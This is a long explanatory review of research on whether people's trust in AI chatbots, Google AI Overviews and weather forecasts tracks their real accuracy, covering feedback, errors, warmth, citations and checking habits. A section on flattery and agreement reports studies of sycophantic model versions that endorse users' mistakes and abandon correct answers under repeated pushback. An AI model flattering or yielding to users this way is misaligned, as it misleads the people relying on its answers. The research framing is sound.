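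Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Advice from the accurate advisers still changed people's judgements somewhat more, although agreement had a larger effect. People's behaviour therefore reflected differences in accuracy that their ratings did not, the reverse of the GPT-4.5 result, so neither measure can replace the other. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings far more, but people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

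In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed most often when people felt sure of their answers. With feedback, they preferred the adviser who agreed most often when they felt unsure, and who therefore gave them more new information.

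These experiments help explain why the students in Experiment 2 of Jones and colleagues learned so little. The first four questions always included two that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong. An always-right assistant agreed with the first pair and disputed the second, and an always-wrong assistant did the opposite. Either way, the student saw two agreements and two disagreements, so the design removed the signal that people had used in the dot experiments. That makes it a fair test of learning on questions where people's confidence is no guide, but it makes learning harder than it would be on subjects they know well. For example, a keen gardener would probably notice if a chatbot were wrong about roses every time.

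For many questions people ask chatbots, agreement between the chatbot's answer and their own is a weak or misleading sign of accuracy. People often have no answer of their own to compare. Chatbots are trained on text that people wrote, so they may repeat their users' misconceptions, and a chatbot that flatters its users will agree with them more often without being right more often.

High expectations also slow learning. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes an experiment in which people kept overestimating advisers' expertise after meeting each of them several times. Using computer models, the researchers attributed this to optimistic first impressions combined with confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs. Optimistic people who weighed the evidence fairly would have reached the right estimate, and confirmation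 bias without the optimism would not have produced a consistent overestimate. If most people begin with high trust in chatbots, as in the experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the same combination could keep that trust too high.

### Reactions to a visible error

Visible errors can also push trust too low. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are less forgiving of errors by machines than by people. In each of five studies, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's less accurate ones, usually their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it miss, were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both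 sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Watching a person make larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person's forecasts.

The first study asked 361 people to predict how business students would rank among their classmates, as a percentile from 0 to 100. Afterwards, participants estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own had come within five percentiles of the truth. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the average bonuses, since participants earned a dollar for each forecast that close.

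| What people had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 47% | 37% |
| The model only | 28% | 33% |
| Both forecasters | 37% | 32% |
| Actual result | About 18% | About 14% |

Seeing the model's errors brought people's estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth, but they corrected their view of the model far more than their view of themselves. A justified fall in trust after an error can therefore still lead to a worse choice, if the alternative is even less accurate and people don't lower their opinion of it too.

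Dietvorst and colleagues studied forecasts, which nearly always miss by some amount, so anyone who watched the model saw it err repeatedly. A chatbot's answer to a factual question can be exactly right, and when it is wrong the user often doesn't find out. The researchers expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, a situation much like that of most chatbot users.

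In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. A poor record reduced GPT-5's persuasiveness far more than it reduced that of human advisers, but GPT-5 remained at least as persuasive as equally error-prone humans.

### Recovery after an error

An earlier experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), examined what happens after a run of errors ends. People judged 60 answers from a simulated AI and bet up to ten cents each time that their judgement was correct. The AI stated its confidence in each answer, and people learned after every bet whether the answer was right. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For some participants, it gave several wrong answers with high confidence after the tenth question and then returned to normal.

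| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

One confident error had no clear effect on people's bets, but five reduced them by more than a cent, and further errors lowered them only a little more. People were partly mistaken to raise their bets again so slowly. After question 40, those who had seen five confident errors could again tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Some caution made sense, because an AI that has had one bad spell may have another.

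People's bets fell less after the AI gave five right answers with very low confidence than after it made five confident errors. The AI in this game was a random number generator and the questions were invented, so people couldn't look up the answers, but they also had no explanations to judge.

People's reactions to modern chatbots depend on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) classified responses to three kinds of chatbot mistake. After a hallucination, about 20% of responses made trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance, 18% expressed distrust, and 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes. After an ordinary factual error, 12% made trust conditional and 9% expressed distrust. Biased answers drew the mildest reaction, with 40% of responses treating the error as minor. People made these statements just after an error, and the experiments with GPT-4.5 give reason to doubt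 that they predict behaviour.

Trust after an error also depends on who corrects it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew gave participants false information. Participants dropped the false belief equally well whether Drew, a web page or another chatbot corrected it, but Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. When it did, participants tended to see the error as an honest mistake, although some did not regain their original level of trust.

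Drew made the same error in every version, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Continuing to trust a chatbot that corrects itself is justified if it catches most of its errors. A chatbot that catches one error in ten might seem equally honest, and a user who relied only on its corrections would never learn about the other nine.

### What a few checks can show

Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely as prompt or clear as it was for the students in Experiment 1. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, that a failed job application may have nothing to do with the chatbot's suggestions, and that some historical and political questions never get a settled answer. For most factual questions, people find out whether the chatbot was right only if they check its answer.

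Suppose someone reads 200 AI answers, of which 90% are right, and checks 20 at random. On average, two of the 20 will be wrong. If the person assumes that the 180 unchecked answers were right, they will count two errors in 200 and put the accuracy at 99%. If they use only the checked answers, they will get 18 out of 20, the correct figure of 90%.

That estimate is still very imprecise. With 18 right answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the source's accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%, so the source could be wrong almost a third of the time or almost never.

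A change in accuracy is even harder to notice. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the person will find an average of one error in 20 checks instead of two. About 39% of the time, they will find at least as many errors after the improvement as before it. Someone who counts unchecked answers as right will see accuracy rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

As with the improvement in Google's AI Overviews, an 80% chance of detecting the rise takes hundreds of checked answers, here about 430 chosen at random from each period:

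$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.05)}{(0.95-0.90)^2} \approx 430$$

Someone who asks ten questions a day and checks one would need more than a year to collect enough checked answers for each period they want to compare, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. One person can therefore detect a very bad source from experience, but not an ordinary improvement, so it might help to show users a track record based on many people's checks.

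People usually check answers that look wrong rather than a random sample, which biases their estimate of accuracy. Suppose 40 of the 200 answers look suspicious. An older and a newer model each get 20 answers wrong, but the newer one writes more convincingly, so fewer of its errors look suspicious and get checked.

| | Look suspicious | Look fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 40 | 160 | 200 |
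| Wrong answers, older model | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong answers, newer model | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Both models were right 90% of the time, but a person who checks 20 of the suspicious answers from each will find about six errors from the older model and two from the newer one. If they treat those checks as typical, they will conclude that accuracy has risen from 70% to 90%. If they count unchecked answers as right, they will conclude that it has risen from 97% to 99%. Either way, their trust rises because the newer model's errors are harder to spot.

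Checking suspicious answers is still the best way to catch errors when time is limited. With the older model, 20 such checks would find six errors, while 20 random checks would find two. But a person who also wants to know how accurate the source is has to check some answers that look fine and tally the two groups separately. About 30% of the older model's suspicious answers and 5% of the others would be wrong. Applying those rates to the 40 suspicious answers and the 160 others gives 12 and eight errors, which add up to the correct total of 20.

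## What people judge by when they cannot check

People who can't check an AI answer have to judge it by how it looks and sounds. In recent experiments, a warm tone, agreement with the user and a few citations each made people more likely to trust or accept an answer, even when these features didn't indicate whether it was right. Few people open the pages that an answer cites, and those who open them seem to do so more out of habit than because a particular answer is wrong.

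### When a cue helps

A cue helps only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Its strength is the ratio between the two shares:

$$\text{odds after seeing the cue} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers with the cue}}{\text{share of wrong answers with the cue}}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones link to an official website.

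| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an official link | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| Without one | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| All answers | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have a link, the ratio is 2, so seeing a link doubles the odds that the answer is right, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. The ratio for a missing link is 20/60, which cuts the odds to 3 to 1. If the developer then adds official links to every answer, the ratio becomes 1 and a link no longer indicates accuracy. A reader who still trusts an answer more because it has a link is then mistaken. Relying on a cue with a ratio below 1 is worse, because wrong answers have it more often than right ones.

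Readers lack the feedback they need to learn these ratios. They probably fall back on habits from older kinds of text, where fluent prose and references took effort and often came from someone who knew the subject. A language model can produce both very easily.

### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of a warm style. They had 199 participants answer six questions with help from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1, and randomly gave each participant a neutral or a warm version. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Its answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so only the style differed. Both versions were wrong on three of the six questions, so the ratio for warmth was 1.

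Each question had four options, and the chatbot's answer appeared on the page automatically. Participants could then question the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or visit any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

Warmth raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.72 and with a right one by 0.66. The table converts these effects into percentages for a participant with average trust, confidence and so on, whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong.

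| Chatbot's answer | Agreed with the neutral chatbot | Agreed with the warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35% | 53% |
| Right | 75% | 85% |

These percentages are imprecise estimates from the study's statistical model, not direct counts. If the neutral figure for wrong answers is 35%, the 95% interval for the effect of warmth gives a warm figure between 37% and 68%.

Yazan and colleagues stress the effect of warmth on wrong answers, because only that effect was statistically significant (p = 0.030). But the effect on right answers was almost the same size and only just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057). The simpler conclusion is that warmth made people readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. The estimates also adjust for people's confidence and for how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants reported both after answering, so warmth may have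 affected them too, in which case adjusting for them could distort the result.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version were not detectably less likely to choose the right option. This can happen even if they agreed with the chatbot more, because people who rejected its wrong answer could still pick one of two other wrong options.

Few participants seemed aware of the chatbot's style. Only seven mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those saw it as a reason for distrust. Even the neutral version scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so comparing the warm version with a cold one might have shown a larger difference.

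Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. Unlike a warm tone, it can make answers less accurate, because a model that agrees with everything will endorse its users' mistakes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the default had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

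| Version | Right on neutral knowledge questions | Right on factual questions after repeated challenges | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| Default | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The knowledge questions and the factual questions come from different tests, so their scores can be compared only within each column. All four versions scored about the same on the knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic version ended with the right answer only 9% of the time.

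For the last column, Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one personal conflict from opposite sides. In a quarter of the pairs, even the default version told both people they were not at fault. A chatbot's assurance that a user was not at fault is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

In a separate experiment, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. They rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5 and in the default version at 4.26. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. In 13.9% of discussions with it, people ended up less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the default.

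So people trusted the default version more, even though it was less reliable under pressure. This doesn't show that they preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers, so the objective version couldn't earn trust by being accurate. Its instructions also changed its tone, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or how the assistant expressed it.

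An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found a clearer preference for flattery. People rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and were 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. The results were the same whether people read a hypothetical chat or took part in a live one.

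However, people do not always respond better to more flattery. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in trust, respect or satisfaction between the default version and either sycophantic one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. In most conditions, people found mildly supportive responses the warmest, and perceived warmth fell once the flattery became heavy. People also recognized the flattery, with perceived sycophancy rising most sharply between the supportive responses and the flattering ones.

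People who notice flattery may discount it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants took an AI's agreement as real validation of their ideas, especially when its tone was neutral. Others compared the AI to a "yes man" and trusted it less. Ten participants complained that it agreed with them without adding good arguments. Agreement in a neutral tone may therefore mislead more people than open praise does.

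Sycophancy also makes asking a chatbot whether it is sure a less reliable check. When a user questioned an answer in one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the objective version changed its answer incorrectly in 4% of cases and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 15%. If a model gives in whenever a user objects, its second answer mostly reflects the user's own opinion.

### Chat compared with static text

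Little research compares how people judge the same information in a chat and on a page. According to a summary by Yazan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues found that people find information more credible in a conversation than in static text, such as a Wikipedia article, and are worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation.

Other comparisons change the content as well as the format. Yazan and colleagues also cite Si and colleagues (2024), whose participants checked claims faster with ChatGPT than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but were less accurate when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Students in the study by Jones and colleagues abandoned more correct answers after a conversation than after a one-line hint, but the conversation included arguments that the hint did not. Longer explanations can by themselves raise people's confidence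 in an answer.

People may think an answer is accurate because it is easy to understand. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Participants who relied mainly on chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low.

The label "AI" may instead lower trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults the text of real Google AI Overviews on nine topics, from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the text presented as AI output, and others saw the same text as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the AI version less. This finding is less certain than the study's others because it was the only one whose statistical significance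 changed when the researchers repeated their tests with another method.

### Whether citations raise trust

Li and Aral also gave some participants AI answers with references. The references raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was larger for people without a college degree. It was significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation policy, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs.

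The answers were the same with and without references, so the extra trust was unwarranted, as it would be if people trusted a model more because its interface looks good.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random ones, taken from pages that had come up for earlier participants' questions and usually unrelated to the answer. The table gives the average trust ratings with relevant and random citations combined.

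| Citations | Average trust (out of 10) | Participants who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 25% |
| Five | 8.17 | 58% |

One citation raised trust about as much as five did, though people shown five were much more likely to check at least one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, they estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points from random citations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

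It is also unclear why answers with random citations were rated lower than those with valid ones. Participants could see where a citation led only by holding the mouse over it, and they did so for 9.8% of answers. Even the answers whose random citations they checked averaged 7.55, which is too high to explain much of the 0.27-point difference. The rest may be a chance difference between the groups, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if ten people had given them.

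Both studies found that adding citations raises trust. Li and Aral found that invalid references raised it as much as valid ones, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment, random citations produced significantly less trust than relevant ones. Li and Aral's result is probably more reliable because their experiment was much larger and their analysis accounted for repeated ratings from the same person.

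### How often the cited page supports the claim

Readers can't tell if a Google AI Overview is accurate from the fact that it has a citation. All 7,583 Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one, and the typical Overview had eight. Having a citation is therefore equally common among right and wrong Overviews, so the ratio for this cue is 1.

The content of the cited pages is more useful. Xu and colleagues found that these pages supported 89% of the Overviews' claims, including 4% that they supported only in vaguer terms. Oumi's audit seems to give a much worse result, with the linked pages failing to fully support 56% of correct answers. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues counted claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' collection contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only 0.89¹³,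 or about 22%, of Overviews would be fully supported. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain Overviews, which would raise that share, but most claims can be supported even when few whole answers are.

Looking only at the name of a cited website saves time but is little help in judging whether the site supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources cited in Google's Overviews was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. The cited sites were fairly reputable, averaging 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same pages. But even when the source is a respected newspaper, the reader has to open the page to find out whether the newspaper reported the claim.

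### How often people open the sources

People rarely check AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did after seeing the search page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
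| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Searches that produce summaries are, among other differences, longer than other searches and more often phrased as questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data more fully in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The gaps in clicks and ended sessions remained after they controlled for these differences and each person's general habits, but they caution that browsing records can't establish cause.

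*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results. Xu and colleagues give the reduction as 38% and add that users were no more satisfied with their searches. Pew's figures of 8% and 15% amount to a relative difference of 47%, so the summaries themselves probably account for most of that difference.

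A visit without a click isn't necessarily a case of overreliance. A wrong answer does little harm to someone who wants the year a film came out, and browsing records don't show who already half knew the answer. Even when there was no summary, people clicked no results on 85% of visits. But whatever their reasons, people who open one cited source in every 100 summaries can learn very little about how well the sources support the text. At the length and support rate that Xu and colleagues measured a year later, 100 Overviews would contain about 1,300 claims, and roughly 140 of them would lack proper support.

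People who use chatbots for news report clicking through to sources far more often. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Since 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, that is about 44% of those users (37% to 53%, allowing for rounding). The figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) are also shares of all respondents, and they are higher largely because many more people get news that way.

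The Reuters Institute's 44% and Pew's 1% measure different things. Pew recorded what happened on each visit, while the Reuters Institute asked people about their own habits, which they may misremember or exaggerate. The chatbot users had also chosen to ask about the news, and most of them follow it keenly, whereas Google shows people summaries whether or not they want them.

Clicking is an imperfect measure of checking because people click out of interest as well as doubt, and browsing logs record both in the same way. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% say they do so for more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users are more likely than the others to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. In Li and Aral's experiment, however, people with more trust in AI answers clicked more and spent less time evaluating the answers.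 Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that people checked citations more often when they trusted the answer less.

### Who checks

Whether someone checks an AI answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 opened them for some questions but not others. In the study's model, differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors leave unexplained, and differences between questions account for none.

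Participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Warmth made no detectable difference either. People checked websites somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but their sense of difficulty was a poor guide to its errors. When they thought a question was hard, they rejected the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

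Trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor of checking. Participants one standard deviation above average in trust had about 15 times lower odds of opening an ordinary website. Trusting participants were more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is a weak check if the chatbot repeats its error or agrees with them. Knowledge of terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not predict checking, though people who knew more of them did better when the chatbot was wrong.

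Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude participants had before the task, but they measured it afterward. By then, participants who had looked up the answers and caught the chatbot's errors had good reason to report less trust. The link between low trust and checking may therefore exist partly because checking lowered trust.

The researchers edited the chatbot's right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, and all six questions were about difficult facts with conflicting sources. People might be more selective if some answers were obviously odd or had serious consequences. The sample was also unusual, because most people dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software.

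Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that checking depends heavily on personal habits, though the presentation of an answer can still affect those habits. Men, liberals and city dwellers were more likely to check citations, while the type of question made no significant difference. But people who saw five citations were more than twice as likely to check one as people who saw a single citation.

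### A second AI or a web search

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study who opened more AI sources, such as another chatbot or a Google summary, were more accurate. For those one standard deviation above average, the odds of answering correctly were about a third higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. Opening more ordinary websites had no such link with accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI sources than usual. Those who consult a second AI may be more careful or better at judging answers, and might have done just as well without it. This gives a reason to doubt their suggestion that consulting another AI helps people avoid errors.

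A second AI may still be useful despite the lack of a link within people. People may look further when a question is hard for them, and the difficulty could cancel out the benefit of the extra source. The same problem affects the result for web search. The test of web search was also unusually severe, because the researchers drew the wrong options from common misleading search results. For one question (when a country first recognised internet access as a basic right), even the correct answer is open to dispute.

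Using other AI sources was clearly linked to accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when a second source matters most, the link was weak enough to be chance. Another AI might reassure people about a right answer but repeat a wrong one, especially if both systems draw on the same misleading pages. To find out whether the second source itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to consult another AI, search the web or do neither.

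## Weather forecasts, where errors are easy to see

If public trust tracks accuracy anywhere, it should for weather forecasts. People see a new forecast every day, often with a number, and know by the next evening whether it rained. In experiments that imitate these conditions, people trust forecasts less when the errors are larger. But their trust seems to recover only partly when the errors shrink, and they may trust warnings that miss most of the danger as much as they trust better ones.

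Weather forecasts have improved a lot within living memory. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a psychology dissertation from the University of Washington, LeClerc (2014) reports that US forecasts of the daily high temperature three days ahead missed by an average of 6°F in 1972 and by about 3°F four decades later. LeClerc also reports that three-day forecasts of where a hurricane would come ashore missed by about 350 miles in the mid-1980s and later by about 100.

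### Reading a reliability diagram

A single day can't show whether a forecaster was right to give a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists therefore check many forecasts with a reliability diagram. They group the forecasts by stated probability, then plot how often it rained in each group against that probability. If the forecaster's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, as NOAA's *Probability Verification* explains. A point below the diagonal means it rained less often than forecast.

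Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 20 days and it rains on ten of them. The point is at 50%, well below the diagonal, but this could be bad luck. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, calculate the range that would contain the observed share 99% of the time if the stated probability were correct:

$$f \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

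Here *f* is the stated probability and *N* is the number of forecasts. For 20 forecasts of 70%, the range is 44% to 96%, so ten rainy days (50%) are not good evidence of an error. For 200 forecasts, the range is 62% to 78%, so 100 rainy days (also 50%) are good evidence of one. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) proposed drawing a similar range on the diagram, because the points are hard to judge by eye.

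For a larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim collected almost 13 million rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service and two companies between November 2008 and October 2010. The table shows their results for 193,845 forecasts that one of the companies, The Weather Channel, made for California and Nevada.

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained, all forecasts | How often it rained, forecasts for nine days ahead |
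|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 11% | 16% |
| 20% | 16% | 19% |
| 30% | 34% | 24% |
| 40% | 48% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 46% | 37% |
| 70% | 79% | – |
| 80% | 86% | – |
| 90% | 90% | – |
| 100% | 97% | – |

Across all forecasts, the observed frequency of rain was within ten percentage points of most stated chances. The exception was a forecast of 60%, after which it rained slightly less often than after a forecast of 40%. This was largely because the channel often gave a 60% chance of rain eight or nine days ahead, when it had far too little information to be that confident.

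Forecasts for distant days are necessarily less informative, but they can still be well calibrated. A forecaster who knows nothing about the ninth day can state the average frequency of rain for that time of year. Across the country, The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead scored worse than this method would have. Bickel and Kim explain that the channel's staff rarely edited forecasts beyond six days, so the public was seeing raw computer output.

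### How well official forecasts do

The National Weather Service has given the public rain probabilities since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Their *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992) again found official rain forecasts fairly well calibrated, though weaker at separating wet days from dry ones.

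Most of the service's probabilities in 2008–2010 were slightly off by a strict statistical test, but with so many forecasts, even a small gap fails that test. Adding five percentage points to next-day forecasts of between 40% and 80% in the warmer half of the year would have brought them closer to the observed frequencies, a change few people making everyday plans would notice.

Bickel and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with the score they would get by forecasting the average frequency of rain every day. For next-day forecasts from October to March, the service's Brier score was 0.090, and always forecasting the average would have scored 0.170. The skill score is 1 − 0.090/0.170, or about 47%. It fell to 41% for forecasts two days ahead and 33% for three.

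Rain forecasts seem to have improved less than temperature and hurricane forecasts. In Murphy and Winkler's 1992 study, the skill scores for rain forecasts one, two and three days ahead were 57%, 38% and 30%. By 2008–2010, the two- and three-day forecasts were slightly better, but the next-day forecasts look worse, perhaps because the older sample was much smaller and covered different places.

### The wet bias

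Commercial forecasters have been less careful with small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim recorded The Weather Channel's forecasts for 42 US locations from November 2004 to January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

Forecasters call this overstatement the wet bias. It was worst between April and September, when the average same-day forecast was a 26% chance of rain and it rained 18% of the time. Someone who cancels outdoor events at a 15% risk of rain would have cancelled on many days when the real risk was about 5%.

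The usual explanation is that audiences mind unexpected rain more than an unexpectedly dry day. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't object when a forecaster predicts rain and the day turns out fine, but curse the forecaster if unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Silver also quotes Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, as saying that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces Silver's broader charge that private forecasters may knowingly risk accuracy to please viewers.

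Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters did not edit the probabilities themselves. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and a program then altered the numbers just enough to fit. The program counted anything below 30% as dry, so a dry description fit 5% and 20% equally well. Both explanations may be true. A faulty tool could have caused the bias, and the company would have had little reason to fix it quickly because viewers complained only about unexpected rain.

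The channel also avoided forecasts of 50%, in this case deliberately. Bickel and colleagues report that it thought users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But it rained on only about 22% of the days in their data, so 50% is a strong forecast of rain.

By 2008–2010, the excess in next-day forecasts for the warmer months had fallen from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6, but in the colder months it had grown from 1.4 to 3.2. The later study did not test same-day forecasts, where the bias had been worst.

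A viewer could have discovered the original bias without any expertise. They would have needed about 45 forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 5.5% from the stated 20%. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain in 28% of its same-day forecasts, so recording enough of them, and whether it rained each time, would have taken about five months. That is far less work than checking hundreds of AI answers to detect an ordinary improvement, but probably still more than most viewers would do.

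### Whether trust follows

It is much easier to show that forecasts have improved than that people trust them more. Hurricane evacuation rates are a rough measure of whether people rely on forecasts more than they used to. According to studies LeClerc cites, 42% of people under mandatory orders left before Hurricanes Hugo (1989) and Andrew (1992), and 64% before Floyd (1999). About 60% complied before Ike (2008), but only 33% of those interviewed in New York's lowest-lying zone left before Sandy (2012).

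These figures show no steady rise, even though errors in landfall forecasts fell by about 70%. But they are weak evidence about trust. Someone who completely believes the forecast can still stay at home because evacuating costs money or they have nowhere to go, and New Yorkers have less experience of hurricanes than people in Florida.

LeClerc tested the effect of accuracy on trust more directly, in an experiment where 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a forecast of the low temperature and could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $6,000. They learned the actual temperature after every decision, and good decisions earned them a few real dollars. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

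| Order of the forecasts | Trust when errors were small (out of 5) | Trust when errors were large (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors first | 2.86 | About 2.02 |
| Large errors first | 2.36 | 2.02 |

Both groups trusted the more accurate forecasts more. But people who started with the less accurate forecasts rated their trust in the more accurate ones at only 2.36, about half a point lower than people who saw the more accurate ones first. That difference is calculated from the first group's overall average.

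Trust therefore fell by 0.84 points when errors grew but rose by only 0.34 when they shrank. A bad start may have done lasting damage to trust, but boredom could produce the same pattern by lowering trust over the session regardless of the forecasts. A 0.25-point drop from boredom, combined with a 0.59-point shift in either direction from the change in accuracy, would give the same results. A group that saw equally accurate forecasts throughout would have separated the two explanations.

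People also allow for errors that forecasters don't mention. Some students saw only a forecast temperature, and those who described using a cutoff to decide whether to salt set it at about 34°F on average, two degrees above freezing. They evidently knew that frost could follow a forecast of 34°F.

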